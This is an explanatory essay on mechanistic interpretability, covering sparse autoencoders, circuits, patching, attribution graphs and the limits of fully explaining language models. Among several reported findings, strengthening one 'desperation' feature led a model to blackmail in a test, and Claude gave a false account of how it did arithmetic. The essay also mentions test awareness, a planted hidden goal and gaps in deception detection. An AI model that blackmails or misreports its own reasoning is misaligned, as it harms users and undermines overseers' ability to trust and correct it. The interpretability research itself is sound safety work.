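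Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Large layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a network must also compute with the features it stores, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof that computing with features in superposition takes more resources than representing them.

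Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must predict what follows four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which has a different correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is always right after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although the model isn't storing more features than it has dimensions. Whether or not superposition is the cause, interpreting a network with polysemantic neurons requires a better unit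 than the neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are in superposition, finding them means working out the strengths of many features from a smaller number of activations. This is usually impossible, because many combinations of features produce the same activations. It becomes possible, though still hard, if only a few features are active at once. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small added network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

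A researcher runs the model on a great deal of text and records the activations at one place in the network. Each record is a list *x*. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of feature number *i*, *wᵢ* is a list of weights for detecting it, and *bᵢ* is a number that sets how good the match must be before the feature counts as active. The dictionary contains a direction *dᵢ* for each feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in *x*. The autoencoder then adds up the directions of the active features to make a reconstruction, *x̂*:

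x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where *c* is a fixed list of numbers, the same for every input. The training program adjusts *w*, *b*, *d* and *c* to reduce this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error, which measures the gap between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses λ (lambda), and a higher value produces fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of each direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every *f* and lengthening every *d* to compensate, without reducing the number of active features.

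The autoencoder learns features without a list of concepts to look for. After training, a person, or more often another AI model, labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. If a feature has a true strength of 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest when *f* is 1 − λ/2. Barez and colleagues review several variants that avoid this. Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features on each input. These variants reconstruct activations better for a given number of active features, but they are not reliably more useful in practice.

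### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

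Many of these features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone. Another responded to errors in computer code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose. When they set this feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. Setting it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. Examining individual neurons would not have revealed most of this, since for 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

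A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. These results largely settled the worry that the method would fail on large models.

### What the dictionaries miss

The reconstructions were far from complete. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. They report that the same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a measure other researchers had used, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations. Deleting them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

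Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a simple linear formula can predict much of the error from the activations, so the autoencoders are systematically missing something, not just losing random noise that might not matter much. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but this helps people understand the model only up to a point, since a dictionary with a separate entry for every input would reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

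Large dictionaries also contain dead features, which almost never activate. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead, and the largest dictionary had the highest share. Dead features turned out to be mostly an engineering problem. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features without precautions, but only 7% in their 16-million-feature dictionary after they changed how training started and added a term to the loss.

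Problems that come from sparsity itself are harder to fix. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 add up to an arrow of length 1. The penalty for describing that arrow with two entries at full strength is 2λ, but with a single extra entry for the combination it would be only λ. If the two features occur together often enough, training favours adding that entry, and the entries for features 1 and 2 then stay inactive on inputs where both properties are present.

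Researchers have found a similar problem, feature absorption, in language models. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Someone who used a "deception" feature as an alarm could miss a common type of deception for the same reason. Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, is a fault. It can be an improvement, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

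The dictionaries also depend on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders of the same kind, trained on the same data but from different random starting values, often share fewer than 50% of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. This is a problem for safety because the most dangerous things a model could do are probably among the rarest in its training data.

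There may be no correct dictionary to find. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. In the three-feature example, the directions add up to zero, so raising all the strengths by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. Strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), for instance, give the same activations. A sparsity penalty selects the first description because it is shorter, but that isn't evidence that the network uses it. Dictionary learning can provably recover the true directions when they are close enough to perpendicular to one another, but Barez and colleagues think a language model's features are probably too entangled for that.

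Practical tests have been disappointing too. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind predicted that probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features would generalise better than ordinary ones to unfamiliar data, because they would rely on cleaner concepts. Mostly they did not, which contributed to the team's decision to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Sharkey and colleagues mention one exception, a single feature that distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the data set's official labels. More often, no small set of features matches the concept a researcher wants.

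One cause may be the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. So a concept's absence from a dictionary does not show that the model lacks it, and Matthias thought that knowing what is absent mattered most.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that comparing them with probes is the wrong test, because a researcher can build a probe only for a concept she has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody was looking for. The Google DeepMind team agrees on this point and credits the autoencoders with helping researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing, extract a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and find signs of planning.

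Anthropic still uses them to study worrying behaviour. According to the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal research notes, its researchers usually start with transcripts in which a model behaved badly and look for the important features that were active. These features may reveal more general tendencies, such as signs of distress or an awareness of being tested. The work is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many concern syntax or particular words.

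One partial remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In a test, a small model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The usual features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, but the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge chose averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. However, when it used features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with the usual ones, so averaging loses detail.

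Although dictionaries vary between training runs, Hu and colleagues cite a finding that the subspaces occupied by the features can still be reproducible even when individual features differ. If so, researchers may be finding something real about a model but be wrong to treat each feature as a natural unit. Others have tried to remove the ambiguity by adjusting the language model and the autoencoder together so that the feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another. This makes the features easier to recover, but it also changes the model.

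Newer tools address another weakness of sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's state at one place but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of the network from its input, using a few features from a dictionary, so its features describe steps in the computation. Barez and colleagues report that transcoders perform at least as well as sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, which lets researchers follow a feature through the network. It can also learn one dictionary for two models, such as a model before and after further training, to find what has changed.

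Cross-layer transcoders are the basis of attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output. Explaining the model in general is harder than explaining one output. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), from Anthropic, argues that a central obstacle is interference, this time between a network's weights.

### What a labelled feature tells a person

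Suppose an engineer receives a feature labelled "green". She knows that it was highly active on passages that, as far as the labeller could tell, had greenness in common, but she does not yet know what the model does with the feature.

The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but when they suppressed the second, the answer didn't change. They then looked at which later features each one was connected to and found that the second was about the numerical codes that web designers use for colours. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

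They also tested whether standard descriptions help to identify the feature that matters. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing scores about 0.5. Given the passages that most activated each feature and the words it promoted, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.446, barely better than chance. Adding the features' connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, so standard descriptions may do better in general. But such cases can matter a great deal. Among several features about desperation, the researchers found only one that made a model resort to blackmail in a test when they strengthened it. The others'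 connections suggested that they were about discussing desperation, not acting on it.

Labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that applies to every use of "stop" gets a high score on one automatic test, because it covers all the right cases and the test hardly counts the wrong ones. Sharkey and colleagues report that people gave very different meanings to the same direction in a language model depending on which dataset the examples came from. People can even find plausible meanings for arbitrarily chosen directions. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat any label as a hypothesis that needs testing.

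Even if every label were correct, there would be too many for a person to read. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million features that were not dead. At one minute per label, reading them all would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, and that dictionary covers only one place in one model from 2024. It therefore fails the test that a human must be able to grasp the result. A person could search the labels instead, but would find only the dangers they had thought to look up.

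A list of the concepts a network represents is also not enough to establish what the network can do. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Any model that can follow a detective novel must represent deception somehow. The tracing condition requires someone to understand what a system can do, and that depends on how the network combines its features to produce an output. Many features are active at once, and there are vastly more possible combinations than features.

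## Circuits: explaining a single output

Many features are active whenever a language model produces a token. Researchers who want to know how these features combine usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for its circuit, the part of the network's computation that they think produces it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a network as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the computation and whose edges are the effects nodes have on one another. A circuit is a set of nodes responsible for some behaviour. The nodes can be large components, single neurons or features. A circuit is only useful if it is fairly small, since the whole network is trivially a circuit for everything it does.

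Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with two main kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain neurons like those described earlier and process each position in the text separately. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. A head computes how much weight to put on each earlier position and copies information mostly from the positions with the most weight. Researchers say the head *attends* to those positions.

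### Testing a circuit by activation patching

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which activations carry the information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
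3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for every other activation of interest.

Researchers usually measure the answer by its logits, the scores that the model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let *m* be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". One way to score the patch is:

effect = (*m* before the patch − *m* after the patch) / (*m* before the patch − *m* on the Louvre prompt)

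If *m* is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and −2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Changing this one activation moves *m* three-quarters of the way to its value on the Louvre prompt, where the answer is "Paris".

The other prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them can't reveal which parts of the model handle English or locations. To find where the model represents the language, the researcher could use an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead. The results also hold only for the kinds of prompt she tried.

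Patching can test two different things. Call the prompt on which the behaviour occurs *clean* and the one on which it doesn't *corrupted*. If copying a clean value into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, that value is *sufficient* for it. If copying a corrupted value into the clean run destroys the behaviour, the clean value was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose that two nodes, A and B, both feed into the answer:

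| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Nothing changes | The behaviour stops |
| The answer needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes |

A sufficient node may also perform only the last step of the computation. In an example they invented, a head copies information about the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron's value is enough to bring back "Prize" because that value already reflects what the head did, so someone who stopped after finding the neuron would miss the head.

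Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a whole circuit. It should be *faithful*, performing the task about as well as the full model when researchers fix everything outside the circuit at an average value. It should also be *complete*, containing every node the model uses for the task, and *minimal*, containing no irrelevant nodes. Their faithfulness criterion tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the term now often refers more broadly to how closely an explanation matches the network's actual computation.

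A circuit can be sufficient on every test prompt without being complete. Suppose a model uses route A to produce instructions for making a poison, and route B takes over whenever A fails. A researcher who has found only A fixes everything else at its average value, sees that the model still gives the instructions, and reports that A is the circuit. Engineers then delete A to make the model safe, but the model still gives the instructions through route B. The researcher could have discovered the problem by deleting A from both her circuit and the full model, because only the circuit would have stopped giving the instructions.

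Real models have such backup routes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a deleted component's effect. Testing a component by deleting it can therefore make it look much less important than it is.

### Twenty-six heads for one piece of grammar

Wang and colleagues found what is probably the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

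They worked backwards from the output with a form of patching that changes a node's effect on one later node without changing its other effects. For comparison, they used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no answer was correct. They first found three heads near the end of the network and called them name movers. These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and promoted whichever name they attended to.

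The name movers attended to "Mary" and not to "John" because earlier heads suppressed their attention to "John". Those heads relied on others that detected that "John" had already appeared. The whole circuit finds the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Surprisingly, two of these heads consistently made the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it was wrong. Several others contributed little until the researchers deleted the name movers, and then took over their function.

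The circuit failed the most demanding tests that Wang and colleagues ran, and they left the MLP layers largely unexamined. Deleting any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but deleting all of them made the model unable to do the task. So even this careful study did not fully explain how a very small model chooses between two names.

Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives some of the reasons: the right answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary, and there is earlier work to compare against. Most of what people ask of a frontier model lacks these convenient properties. The circuit is now so well known that newer models can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of head but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery.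 An AI system that appears to rediscover this circuit may be repeating what it learned in training.

### Attribution graphs and the capital of Texas

An attention head is a coarse unit, since one head can do many unrelated jobs. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for building circuits from features instead, in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers, then replace those layers with it. The resulting *replacement model* does roughly what the original does, but with parts that people can label. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

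The replacement is far from exact. In tests on a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore make two corrections before explaining a particular output. They add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the original's activations and the replacement's, and they fix the attention weights at the values the original computed. With these corrections, the replacement reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did.

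On a single prompt, the direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (strength of the connection from *s* to *t*)

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these effects for all active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of effects, so a program removes the least important nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of what the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

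*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with an unfinished statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

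The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Dallas was also connected directly to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they examined.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's main steps on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced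 the capital of California.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published examples are successes. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the discoveries they describe cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), adds that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

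Some of the failures have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature active on option B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that part of the computation went through the attention weights, which the method takes as given. In another case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. This failure matters because people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

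The replacement model can also reach the right answer by the wrong steps. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, one type of transcoder showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer type collapsed the chain into a single early step. This makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may use the longer chain. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects were quite similar one layer later but diverged more and more in the layers after that.

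Many of these problems may be temporary. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced free tools for tracing models whose parameters are public. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work. But Lindsey and colleagues advise against relying on the 2025 method to certify a model. They think it would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

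### Models trained to have small circuits

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

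They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well with every other node fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

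One of these circuits closes quoted text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely.

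Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Tests confirmed this error in the model and in dense models of similar ability. Knowing this mechanism let people predict a weakness and confirm it by testing, which is much closer to what the tracing condition requires than explaining an output they have already seen.

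Later work has both supported and complicated these results. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that searching for the smallest circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

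Its clearest example involves sentences like "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", in which the model must choose "him" or "her". In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works for a sentence about Rita and Mia. The full model got 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender right, so it must usually have used a method that works for them. Yet the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong.

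The replication also used the search to look for a nonsensical circuit, one that would follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search still found about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. Apparently, deleting enough of a network in the right places can create a behaviour as well as reveal one. These problems are with the search rather than sparse training itself, and a better test of faithfulness might fix them.

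A more basic objection is that sparse models are new models, not the ones people use, so a company could understand one perfectly and still know very little about the product it sells. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models, and that their method cannot fully interpret a frontier model.

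Gao and colleagues reply first that sparse and dense models may learn similar circuits, so researchers could use a sparse model to learn what to look for in a dense one. The long-list weakness is some evidence for this. Their second reply is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In a test with a four-layer model, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one was correct. A second test, on a different piece of Python grammar, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that companies could build bridges only for important behaviours, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining the whole model. However, deception is much harder to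 define than the choice of a quotation mark.

### A web agent that clicks on things that aren't there

People increasingly use language models as agents, which take many actions in a row and respond to the results. An agent's mistake may not happen at any single token. Even in ordinary text, the cause of a word can arise well before the word itself, where a researcher who examines only that word would miss it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" active before the model had begun the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

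In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested the standard methods on a real fault in agents. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 300 attempts, it took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a particular used car, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. Typically, the agent had settled on a strategy, such as searching, that the page didn't allow.

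The researchers could detect the mistake before the agent had written anything, using a probe trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Given one invented action and one valid action, the probe would pick out the invented one about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction also corrected up to 85% of the invented actions, but it spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

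Explaining the mistake was much harder. If a few components were responsible, adjusting them should have fixed it, but the best adjustment corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Disrupting single components could make the agent fail, but it then produced gibberish instead of the plausible references to missing search boxes that it produced on its own. The probe's direction didn't cleanly explain the mistake either, because it partly reflected how the list of actions was formatted. It lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format.

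Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which of its properties caused the agent to err. The important part of the input also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover that element from the record of its earlier actions, even when the researchers corrupted the list. The record in the text served as a backup, much as a spare attention head can.

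Aghzal and colleagues also could not find a proper comparison. The Colosseum experiment works because the two prompts differ in one word, but a valid action and an invented one usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to make matching pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. Once the agent acts differently, it also sees a different page, so the two runs stop being comparable after one step.

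Length is a problem in itself, because at two hours per token, a person would need about a working year to trace a 1,000-token answer. Most of the tokens would not be worth tracing, but someone would have to identify the ones that were.

This single study tested one fairly small model and used existing tools rather than new ones made for agents, but it shows that people can predict and correct a fault without understanding its cause. An engineer with the probe would know that the agent was about to go wrong and would have some control over it, but would know little about how or why. That is enough for some purposes, but the change of format shows the risk of relying on it, because nothing in the probe's good results on JSON lists suggested that it would do worse on numbered ones.

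### Explanation after the event

Suppose a model tells a patient to take a fatal dose of a medicine. The developer has a record of the conversation, and the model's parameters have not changed, so researchers can rerun the computation as often as they like, changing one thing each time. If they trace the answer to features that fail to distinguish micrograms from milligrams, the developer knows what to repair. If they instead trace it to an instruction that a pharmacy added to the prompt, the pharmacy may deserve part of the blame.

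Such a trace can also give an investigator better evidence than asking the model. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but false. In the circuit the researchers found, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit.

Investigators, however, have to work with whatever prompts led to the accident. If circuit tracing gives insight on a quarter of the prompts that researchers pick, it may well do worse on these, which are likely to be longer and stranger. If the accident involved an agent on a live website, the page may have changed since, in which case nobody will be able to repeat the whole episode.

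Even a perfect attribution graph would come too late to satisfy the tracing condition, which requires that someone at the developer or the pharmacy was in a position to know beforehand that the model could confuse the two units, and roughly when. The graph explains one output on one prompt, and here the researchers would have chosen the prompt because a patient had died.

Once the developer understands the confusion from the trace, it can look for the same features on other prompts. How much it can foresee depends on how widely the circuit applies. The bracket-counting circuit applied to lists that nobody had tried yet. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku also operate beyond their examples, but say they cannot guarantee it.

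## Complete understanding: what it would mean and how far it has got

An attribution graph explains one output, but the developer of a frontier model has to answer for billions. Some researchers therefore want to explain the whole network. If they managed it, a dangerous behaviour could no longer go unnoticed in a part that nobody had examined, and it would seem much more reasonable to demand that someone understand the system well enough to account for everything it does.

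### The case for explaining everything

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal essay on the field's long-term aims, Chris Olah writes that for safety he would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie to us, or never manipulate us. Tests alone cannot establish such a claim, because it covers every possible input and there are far too many to check. Olah suggests that if researchers had a complete set of features, and every behaviour arose from those features, they could go through the features one by one and reason about them instead. He calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

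Olah starts from the smallest parts because he thinks researchers can easily find false support for a plausible theory about a network. Suppose a researcher expects an image network to detect dogs' heads. She trains a probe on an early layer, and it identifies dogs' heads accurately. But that layer may contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well, and the network may not combine them until a later layer. Tracing the connections would reveal the mistake. Olah compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians seldom use in their daily work but can use to check a doubtful claim.

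Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse models, defended the same ambition in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that engineers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, like someone who fixes a bug by changing settings until it disappears. The most capable future systems will probably differ a lot from today's, so developers need knowledge that will also apply to those systems.

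This is a good argument for wanting explanations, but how far an explanation of one network applies to others depends on how similar the networks are. Olah hopes for something like a periodic table of features that recur across models, but admits that researchers might instead have to study each important model afresh. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, say that mechanistic techniques do not generalise between types of model. That seems too strong, since researchers can patch activations in almost any neural network, but it may be true that many of the findings do not generalise.

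Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. One way is to replace a model's activations with the values a written explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. Another is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace an activation with one from a different input when their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. For example, if they believe a neuron only detects whether the text is inside quotation marks, they can swap its activations between two quoted passages. If performance falls, the neuron was doing something else as well.

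Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can come up with, so they have to use weaker ones and tighten them as methods improve. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress. But it also means that nobody knows how far away the goal is, because a test that every method fails completely can't distinguish one that is nearly good enough from a hopeless one.

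There has been real progress on the weaker metrics. The circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over all the training text, rather than only over sentences of the same kind. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward, since his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. He also says that neurons picked at random from these models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

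His plan is to start with a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which he thinks better metrics could make possible. He expects that studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify trying.

### Three strengths of "complete"

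One reply to Gao's essay asks what he means by full understanding, and considers three versions of it, each weaker than the one before:

- *Full grasp*: some particular person can answer any question about the model, without handing it to another system.
- *Answers on demand*: a person can answer any one question about the model, given plenty of time.
- *Better than testing*: a person can give arguments that are much more robust than those from testing and other quick methods, though they fall short of proof.

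No one can achieve *full grasp* of any frontier model. According to the reply, the world is very detailed, models pick up much of this detail, and no human can know it all. To know what a model would say about every river in Siberia, a person would have to know at least everything the model has learned about them. This hardly matters for responsibility, since a librarian can be responsible for a library without having read all the books.

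*Answers on demand* would let the person look things up. The reply is that to be certain of even one answer, she must show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would ever help make a nerve agent. She finds the features that activate on such requests and shows that they reliably cause a refusal. Her answer is still false if an unexamined part of the network bypasses the refusal for requests in Basque, so she would have to examine the whole network to be certain.

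The objection applies mainly to questions about whether a model would *ever* do something, and much less to questions about why it gave one particular answer. But anyone responsible for a model before its release needs to know what it would ever do.

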